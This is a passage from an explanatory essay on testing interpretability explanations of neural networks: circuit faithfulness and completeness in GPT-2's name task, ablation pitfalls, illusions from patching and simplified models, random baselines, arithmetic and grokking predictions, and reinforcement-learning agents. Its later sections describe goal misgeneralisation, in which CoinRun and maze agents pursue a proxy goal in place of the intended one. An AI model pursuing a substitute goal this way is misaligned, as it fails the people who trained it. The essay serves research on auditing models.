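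**Completeness** means that the circuit and the model still match when the same heads are removed from both. A model might do a task through two separate circuits, either of which is enough. An explanation that includes only one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if that circuit were removed from both the model and the explanation, the model would still work and the explanation would have nothing left. When the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, their circuit stayed close to the model. They then searched for sets that made the gap as large as possible, picking heads one by one, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common.

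**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that also removing this one would make a difference. Every head passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness isn't enough. It used only 13 of the 26 heads, but its logit difference was 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it would be the better choice on faithfulness alone. It did much worse than the larger circuit when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, although the search found similarly large gaps in both.

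The backup name movers are why completeness is so hard to achieve. When the team ablated all three name movers, which they had thought produced the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Researchers call this self-repair, and it means that a small effect after ablation doesn't show that a part was unused. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off. But McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation, which they called the hydra effect, in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. If an auditor ablates a suspected harmful mechanism and the behaviour continues, that mechanism may still have been producing the behaviour before the ablation.

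### The same circuit on altered sentences

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her anything, so that both names appeared twice. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. The explanation successfully predicted this weakness, although the team admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without it.

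But the result is also awkward, since an algorithm that discards both names should do no better than guessing. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the model with the isolated circuit on 200 sentences of each type:

| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
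|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

On sentences its algorithm shouldn't be able to handle, the circuit does far better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the circuit is tested. The original circuit has connections from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads, but none from a second "Mary", because the original sentences never had one. Isolating the circuit ablates every connection it doesn't include. The heads can then detect only that John is repeated, which is enough to identify the answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

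Nainani and colleagues then used Wang and colleagues' method to search for new circuits for the altered sentences. Both new circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110, and had faithfulness scores of 77% and 79%. The list of parts therefore generalised well, but the three-step algorithm did not. Among other things, the algorithm ignores the order of the names. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and one previous token head attends mostly to whichever name appeared first. Nainani and colleagues did not fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names, and left that to later work.

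### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues re-examined the 87% score. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the connections outside the circuit matches that description more closely, and gave a median score well over 100%. Resampling activations gave lower scores than averaging them, and ablating at every position in the sentence lowered the scores further. Some combinations of these methods scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one.

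A circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2 (invented numbers), dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 71%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score. The scores for individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but match it poorly on many sentences, which is a problem for anyone worried about rare failures.

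Miller and colleagues checked whether one of these methods is correct by using networks with a known answer. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles short, human-written programs into the weights of small transformers. One such program reports, at each position in a text, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". In the compiled network, one connection carries only the position numbers, which are the same for every text. Resampling replaces them with identical numbers, so the connection seems unnecessary, but the network fails when zero ablation sets them to zero.

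An earlier study had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this network and found all of them imperfect. But the methods used resampling, while the list of correct connections assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the list that fits resampling, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit depends on the type of ablation as well as the task and inputs. For GPT-2 small, zero ablation would also test the components that predict that a name should come next, while mean ablation leaves that prediction in place and tests only the choice of name. Both are reasonable to study, but a faithfulness score means little unless we know which ablation the researchers used.

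### Patches that open a dormant path

Patching a whole head is crude if the head carries several kinds of information, so researchers often patch a single direction in the activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)
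output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output to exactly what the network gives for x = 5, even though neither of these two units normally affects the output. It does so by taking the difference between 1 and 5 from the disconnected unit and adding part of it to the dormant one.

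Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They looked for the position signal in an MLP layer that lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, a layer Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Using an optimiser, they found a direction there that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% when patched. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output cut the reduction to 13.5%. Patching the entire layer instead increased the model's confidence in the right name by 8%. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

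They also found a direction that passed these checks, in the residual stream just after the same layer. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% without the part that the name movers can't read, and made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. So patching a direction can give a valid result, but a change in the output isn't enough to show that the result is valid.

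Several developers of the search method objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the removal check to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Patching that unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 once the disconnected part of its direction is removed, so the check rejects a correct explanation. They also noted that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is a better measure, because several parts of a circuit often share the work and patching one of them may not be enough to change the answer.

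Wu and colleagues are right about the removal check, but the whole-layer result is harder to dismiss. If the layer normally passed on the position signal, replacing all of its activations should have reduced the logit difference, but it didn't. The remaining possibility is that another part of the layer normally cancels the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that this could happen, but doubt that it happens in every layer where such a direction can be found.

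### Many explanations for one network

Even a perfect score may not identify the mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic can do this in more than one way, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "first only" and "second only". The network was small enough for the team to try every circuit and see which of these steps it performs.

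Eighty-five circuits in the network computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. The search was also run in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their variables. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways.

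As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the improvement levelled off after four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Language models are very different from these networks, and nobody can list all their circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects this ambiguity to disappear in language models should show why.

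If someone only wants to predict or control a model on familiar inputs, any explanation that works will do. The choice between explanations matters much more for verification, because explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on new ones.

Some methods find explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. In the paper's own experiments on the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only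 in the middle layers. In another model, probes for the location of places did significantly better than those on random copies in the final layers.

Causal methods have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues' searches also produced explanations for random networks. Sutter and colleagues (2025) reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. They allowed very flexible mappings between the algorithm's variables and the activations, so the mapping itself could perform the computation that the network did not.

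*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running every method on randomised networks too, and reporting how often they score at least as well as the real one. This takes little compute, since 20 random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The test would have caught Sutter and colleagues' random models, but it can't be used to choose between 85 circuits that all work in a trained network. To choose between circuits, the paper recommends more varied interventions, because rival explanations are then more likely to differ in at least one prediction.

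### Known answers and shared standards

The most direct way to find out whether a method works is to test it on networks whose circuit is known, such as those made with Tracr. But Tracr's compiled weights don't look much like trained ones. InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Gupta and colleagues, contains networks trained to follow a specified circuit, so the circuit is known but the weights are more realistic. MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on several models and tasks, including the Mary and John task. In its tests of whether a method can locate a given variable, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

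A published circuit is a less reliable answer key than one built into a network, because it depends on which ablation its discoverers chose. It may also be in the training data of any AI system that researchers ask to find it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 calls the Mary and John circuit "canonical" and lists its heads. The answer cites the published work but attributes it to the wrong organisation.

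Other researchers have tried to make the tests stricter. Shi and colleagues (2024) turned criteria like Wang and colleagues' into formal hypothesis tests. Circuits that researchers had built into a network passed, while those they had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Palumbo and colleagues (2025) proposed a set of axioms for a valid explanation, borrowing from the analysis of computer programs. The axioms require each step of the explanation to match the corresponding part of the network, both alone and in combination with the other steps, so that two errors can't cancel out unnoticed. They applied the axioms to a transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of two-part logical conditions can all be true together. As with modular addition, the network was small and the task was precisely defined.

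In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) suggest using standards from the philosophy of science to choose between explanations that pass the same tests. For example, a good explanation should be simple, predict new observations, and be hard to adjust after a failed prediction. Their motivating example, which Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) also use in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, is a pair of papers that gave incompatible accounts of how networks learn the same algorithmic task. Both had passed peer review, and it took a third paper to show that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

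Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post successful and failed replications and criticisms of published explanations at any time. What researchers learn would gradually be turned into guidelines for auditors. Their first suggestions include running methods on random baselines, trying several sets of prompts and reporting the cases where an explanation fails. They warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist, because a study could satisfy every item and still be wrong.

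## What an explanation predicts about inputs nobody tried

We can trust an explanation more when it correctly predicts behaviour that wasn't used to build it. Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary and John task, for example, correctly predicted that GPT-2 would make more mistakes on sentences that repeated both names. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, point out that interpretability researchers often predict how a model will respond to a change in its mechanism, but seldom how it will respond to new data. They looked for a link between attention patterns and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs in hundreds of transformers. Other studies have had mixed results.

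### Sums that carry too far

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. Training covered fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so the network can't have memorised the answers. It also has to write each answer from left to right, which means producing the leading digits first, whereas a child adding on paper starts with the units and carries leftwards.

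Quirke and Barez found that most digits of the answer depend on three columns. One head supplies the sum of the digits in the column itself, without any carry. A second head distinguishes whether the next column to the right makes a carry (a sum of 10 or more) or would only pass one on (a sum of exactly 9). A third head indicates only whether the column after that makes a carry. The neurons then combine the three results, although the researchers inferred this step without testing it. On sums with no carries, ablating the first head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

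Three columns are enough for 45 + 55, but not for 445 + 555:

| Column | Digits | Carry from the two columns to the right | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 + 0 | None: the hundreds sum to 9, and the tens make no carry by themselves | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 1: the tens sum to 9 and the units make a carry | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1: the units make a carry | 0 | 0 |
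| Units | 5 + 5 | None | 0 | 0 |

For a sum like 445 + 555, this algorithm gives 0000 instead of 1000. The carry starts in the units and has to pass through two nines to reach the thousands, but the algorithm ignores the units when it computes the thousands digit. As predicted, the trained network had low loss on sums like 45 + 55 and high loss on sums like 445 + 555.

Counting errors gives a sharper check. Two random digits make a carry 45% of the time and sum to nine 10% of the time. The probability of a carry followed by two pairs that each sum to nine is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%, at any one place. This can happen at three places in a five-digit sum, so about 1.35% of random sums should go wrong, or 13,500 in a million. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, report that a one-layer network of this type got 12,621 wrong in a million.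 If their test questions were random, this is close to the prediction. The small shortfall may come from the first two digits of the answer, which the network computes by a better method that Quirke and Barez didn't work out.

The mechanism lets us predict exactly where the model fails, at two nines rather than one. Without it, anyone who knows arithmetic might still have guessed that long carries would be hard, and Quirke and Barez had already added extra ones to the training data to speed up learning.

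Quirke and colleagues then tried to remove the fault. They altered 60% of the training questions to include more of the rare hard cases and used networks with two layers. A two-layer network for five-digit addition made no errors in a million questions. This result can't be credited to the extra examples alone, because the number of layers changed too. With one layer, adding more examples with long carries made training faster but did not lower the loss. That fits the explanation, since practice at long carries doesn't help a network that computes a digit from only three columns.

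The two-layer networks use a different algorithm, which labels each column as carry, no carry, or uncertain (if its digits sum to 9). An uncertain column takes the label of the column to its right. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are uncertain and the units are a carry, so both uncertain columns become carries and the thousands digit is 1.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models on numbers of 5 to 15 digits: 16 for addition, 7 for subtraction and 23 for both. Twenty-nine made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. Of these, 27 could add, and an automated search found every part the algorithm needs in all 27, in a workable order. The head that did each job varied from model to model. The team studied four models more closely with activation patching. Swapping only the carry that decided a digit changed exactly that digit, while control swaps did not change it.

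This is good evidence that the models share an algorithm, but not that they contain nothing else. The algorithm is exact, and the team's ordinary program for it made no errors in a million additions. One of the accurate models, for 12-digit addition, made three errors in a million, so something outside the explanation must have caused them. The training recipe also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the algorithm, since one 11-digit model for both operations got 11,066 additions wrong in a million. Quirke and colleagues make no claim about large language models, which add by other means.

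### A network that loses what it learned

The best example of a surprising prediction concerns grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built a theory on Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that weight decay favours the trigonometric algorithm over memorisation. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Training with weight decay minimises

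total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (size of the weights)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If two circuits both fit the training data, this favours the more efficient one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising takes 1 unit of weight for every 100 training pairs, while the algorithm takes 10 units for any number of pairs. Memorising 5,000 pairs takes 50 units, so training favours the algorithm, but memorising 500 pairs takes only 5, so training favours memorising. Both take 10 units at 1,000 pairs, the crossover point that Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

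"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" predicted an effect that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. If a network has already learned the algorithm and then trains on fewer pairs than the critical number, it should go back to memorising, which the paper calls ungrokking. The paper also predicted that accuracy would drop sharply around that number, and that the strength of the weight decay would not affect the final accuracy.

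To test this, they trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until accuracy was 100%. They then continued training on small subsets (390 to 1,494 pairs in one set of runs) and tested the networks on the rest. With small enough subsets, accuracy on the pairs left out fell to almost zero, while accuracy on the pairs still in training stayed at 100%. The drop was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The networks had never been trained on a wrong answer, but they lost the ability to do sums they had previously got right because those sums were no longer in the training data. Networks trained on many other arithmetic and symmetry tasks also ungrokked.

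The theory allowed for another outcome near the critical size, in which neither circuit dominates and test accuracy is intermediate. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 pairs and found it clearly in at least six. In one example, test accuracy rose late in training but only to 83%.

These results support the theory more strongly than the long carries support the account of addition, because few people would have expected them without it. The theory is still incomplete. Networks can grok without weight decay, so something else must sometimes favour the algorithm. The critical size also depends on where training starts. A network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, while networks that already had the algorithm kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000.

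The theory predicts how further training changes a network, not how the network answers a particular question. This still matters for verification, because an explanation of a model applies to its current weights. If a developer later trains the model on a narrow set of examples, the verified procedure may disappear, and accuracy on those examples won't reveal the loss.

### Brackets that look balanced

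The researchers who developed causal scrubbing also tried it on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string, such as "(())", has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and if we read it from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. According to the explanation, different heads in the last layer check these two conditions. They rely on an earlier head that computes, at each opening bracket, what share of the brackets from there to the end are opening ones. A share above one half means the string is unbalanced.

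Some faults give this method a much weaker signal than others. In ")(", the last bracket is an opening one, so its share is 100%. With nine balanced pairs before that ")(" and ten after it, the highest share anywhere in the string is 11 out of 21, or 52%. The early head also gives a little attention to brackets on its left, which brings the figure even closer to 50%. Long strings with a single slight fault are therefore good candidates for fooling the network.

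The researchers saw a related weakness in the head that checks nesting. It often missed strings that end in an opening bracket, which can never be balanced, if most of their other brackets were closing ones. The network could still catch these strings because another head compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The network did struggle on strings designed to be difficult, but the researchers tested their explanation only on random ones.

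Random strings also concealed a mistake in the explanation. In the first version, two heads check only whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Causal scrubbing gave this version 88%, on a scale from 0% for shuffled labels to 100% for the intact network. The heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one, and adding this to the explanation raised the score to 93%. The two versions differ on strings like ")(()", where the numbers are equal but the first bracket is a closing one. The researchers noted that the score of 88% would not by itself have shown that anything was missing.

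The percentages can also make an explanation look better than it is. The combined explanation scored 72%, which corresponds to a loss of about 1.2. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have had a lower loss, about 0.57. The explanation was therefore not good enough to replace the network, but it still captured a lot of what the network does. Its loss was high because the network is very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss.

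### Stand-ins that match only on familiar data

Researchers usually interpret a simplified version of a network instead of the original, for example one that keeps only the directions in which the network's activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) examines whether simplified versions still match the original on new kinds of data.

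For their main task, which also involved brackets, they trained two-layer transformers to supply the correct closing bracket. The 200,000 training strings had 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting. The networks seemed to use a sensible algorithm, in which the first layer computes the depth at each position and the second attends to the most recent unmatched bracket at the same depth.

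Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer, which compares positions using lists of 32 numbers. They reduced these lists to the few directions in which the lists varied most over 1,000 training strings. With only four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified model often gave different answers, so anyone who relied on it would have predicted failures that did not happen.

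The simplified version seemed to preserve whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but not the exact depth. This was usually enough on familiar strings. A simplified version with eight directions reproduced many of the original's errors at depths up to 10, where both attended to brackets two levels too high or too low. But at depths 11 and 12, it failed on some brackets that the original got right.

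In another simplification, the team made the second layer give all its attention to the highest-scoring bracket, instead of spreading some over the others. The simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Depending on the simplification, an auditor could therefore underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities.

The team found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, but agreement was no lower on Java with deeper nesting. The gaps were largest when the next word had already appeared in the code. Simplifying one head that copies such words reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages.

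Choosing the directions using a wider range of data would probably help in some cases, but the added inputs would no longer be new. A direction can also vary very little and still matter for generalisation, and a method that keeps only the largest variations will discard it. Each of these small models had one simplified component, and Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

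### A labelling rule the network may never have learned

In all these cases, the researchers knew roughly what algorithm to expect. In February 2023, Stephen Casper published two challenges in which solvers didn't. For each, he provided a trained network and asked people to find the secret rule behind its training labels and the mechanism the network used. The first network classified images. The second was a one-layer transformer that takes two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. Its labeling rule adds and subtracts points according to several conditions, such as whether x² is less than 200√y, and gives the label 1 if the total is zero or more.

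The transformer labelled 98.6% of the 12,769 pairs correctly, including about 97% of those held out of training. But the first people to solve the challenge argued that it had never learned the rule. They found that it had stored numbers for each possible x and y, which it added to get two sums, and that it output 1 if both sums passed their thresholds. A simplified version with four such lists of numbers reproduced 91.5% of the labels. The network had in effect memorised the shapes that the rule makes on a grid and filled in the gaps between the training points. They thought that no study of the network could recover the formula, because the network didn't contain it.

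They also tested this with causal scrubbing, and the network still gave the correct label for 94% of pairs. But *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* offers a different explanation, in which the network learns a pattern for each value of x, such as "0 up to a certain y, then 1", and builds these patterns from a few simple pieces. Four of its 1,024 neurons are enough to reproduce 98.7% of its answers. Two of the eight attention heads also turned out to matter, though the first solvers had expected to find nothing interesting in any of them. With the other six fixed at their average, the network gave its usual answer 98.9% of the time, compared with 92.9% when all eight were fixed.

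The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a network could use row patterns and still estimate by interpolation where each pattern changes. If they conflict, causal scrubbing gave a good score to a wrong explanation. The second account also includes a transformer built by hand that follows the rule perfectly using a similar mechanism. This proves that the mechanism is possible, but not that the trained network uses it, and the account acknowledges uncertainty.

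Neither explanation contains the formula that generated the labels. The network's mistakes show that it had not learned the formula, though a developer who knew the formula and saw 97% accuracy on held-out pairs might reasonably have assumed it had. The network made no mistakes for values of x where the label is the same for every y, and tended to make the most where the label changes twice. A network can also learn the wrong goal while doing well in training, which has more serious consequences.

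### When a claim about new inputs is justified

These cases suggest that an explanation can support claims about untried inputs only if it covers every part of the network that those inputs can activate and gives an upper limit on the effect of anything it leaves out.

An explanation can easily miss parts that do little on familiar data, like the directions that Friedman and colleagues discarded, or parts that share a job. Quirke and colleagues mapped their networks by ablating one part at a time, then checked the maps by averaging out everything else. A five-digit addition model kept 94% of its accuracy with only 48 of its 152 parts, while a random set of the same size kept none. With resampling instead of averaging, the mapped parts kept 62%. But a six-digit model that both adds and subtracts, when reduced to its mapped parts, kept only about half of its accuracy on subtractions with positive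 answers and 37% on those with negative answers. The map had left out several heads that pass on a borrow together, because ablating any one of them made almost no difference. Putting about ten parts back raised accuracy to at least 94%.

The need for a limit follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose we write each logit as an explained part plus a remainder. The explained parts favour one answer by a margin m, and the remainder never changes any logit by more than r. At worst, it lowers the favoured logit by r and raises a rival by r. The network is therefore certain to give the favoured answer if

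m > 2r

With a margin of 5, a limit of 2 is small enough, but 3 is too large. The limit must also hold for new inputs. Most published scores, such as the share of variance explained, are averages over inputs already run, so they don't provide such a limit.

We can learn more about the remainder by looking for the inputs on which it matters most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) did this for three published circuits, including the one for Mary and John, by searching for inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. Such a search gives a lower bound on the size of r, but not an upper bound.

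Even without such a limit, an incomplete explanation can help testers decide which of 10 billion sums to try. Quirke and Barez left parts of their network unexplained, but their explanation still singled out 445 + 555 as a sum to test, and anyone can run it to see whether the network gets it wrong.

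## Looking for goals inside small agents

An agent is a network that repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results. In a game, for example, it receives the current state, makes a move, and then receives the new state. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make actions that lead to reward more likely. In a small game, researchers can create situations where the intended goal and a substitute goal require different moves, then look inside the network for whatever determines which move it makes.

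### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to collect a coin. The game generates each level at random but always puts the coin at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going to the end therefore earn the same reward in every level, so nobody can tell from an agent's training score which goal it has learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the hazards, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agents' abilities carry over to the new levels but the intended goal does not.

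A test score can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% because the coin is often in the agent's path. The trained agent's better survival could explain the entire difference.

"Go to the end" is also ambiguous, because the agent might be heading for the wall there or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The same network also outputs a value estimate, which predicts future reward and guides training but doesn't choose the moves. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to it. The agent's moves therefore tracked the rightward direction and its value estimate tracked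 the wall, and neither tracked the coin.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

### What the CoinRun agent responds to

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already studied the inside of a CoinRun agent, with the coin in its usual place. Their network received one small image at a time, had no memory, and failed about one level in 200. They used attribution, which divides an output into contributions from different features and places in the image. One middle layer had features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Coins generally raised the value estimate, and hazards lowered it.

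This let the team trace individual failures step by step. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw, and the agent, with no memory of the buzzsaw, drifted too far right in mid-air and hit it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The team also found two brief errors in the value estimate. A curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall registered as a coin, which raised the estimate from 95% to 98%, and the agent's own crouching figure registered as a buzzsaw, which lowered it from 94% to 85%. Neither error affected the agent's play. These explanations are plausible, but the team picked clear examples and didn't test each explanation.

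They did test the features. If a feature is how the network detects buzzsaws, then removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other skills alone. The team edited the weights so that later layers could no longer read the feature, and did the same for enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
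|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The predicted failures appeared, with few others. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the last figure. But when the team made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent failed much less often because of buzzsaws, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

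What Hilton and colleagues located were cues, and their findings about hazards held up in new levels. The coin feature is more awkward. Someone who saw that coins raise the value estimate might conclude that the agent is after the coin. Members of Langosco's team later ran this same published network on levels with the coin moved, and it ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. (Their levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position wasn't the only change.)

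Hilton's team had not claimed that the agent would follow a moved coin, so there is no contradiction. In training, a coin on the screen meant the end of the level was near, so it was good evidence of coming reward whichever goal the agent had. Attribution on familiar levels therefore couldn't distinguish between the two goals any better than the training score could.

### A maze with cheese in the wrong place

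Langosco's team also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) chose one of these networks for *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* because they knew its goal had misgeneralised. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was outside that region, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

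The team first tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner without looking inside it. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two separate at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes held out from fitting. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which had an effect even after the team allowed for the number of steps along the path. That distance shouldn't matter to an agent whose only goal is to take the shortest path to the cheese, since it can't go through walls.

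The researchers then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that maps onto the maze. They identified 11 channels by eye that had high activations where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, though they also carry something else that has a weak effect.

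Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching that activation's position. The method worked best for squares near the route from the bottom left, where the agent starts, to the top right. Averaged over all squares in 13 × 13 mazes, the typical probability of each step towards the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track it.

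The team also tried to strengthen or weaken each goal. They subtracted the network's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent was running made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it had no effect. If these vectors controlled how strongly the network pursues each goal, adding and subtracting them should both have had an effect. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as taking the cheese out of the maze, which suggests that it removes the cheese from the network's representation of the maze without changing its preferences.

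Mini and colleagues say they found representations of a goal and describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". It would be more cautious to say they found where the network keeps the position of one possible destination. They didn't find an equivalent map for the corner, or the part of the network that chooses between the corner and the cheese. Their best predictions of that choice in new mazes came from measuring distances, which doesn't require access to the network's activations.

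### A network that plans ahead

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them. One careless push can make a level impossible, so good players plan ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning alone, without being explicitly trained to plan. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps activations from one move to the next, and it runs all three of its layers three times before each move.

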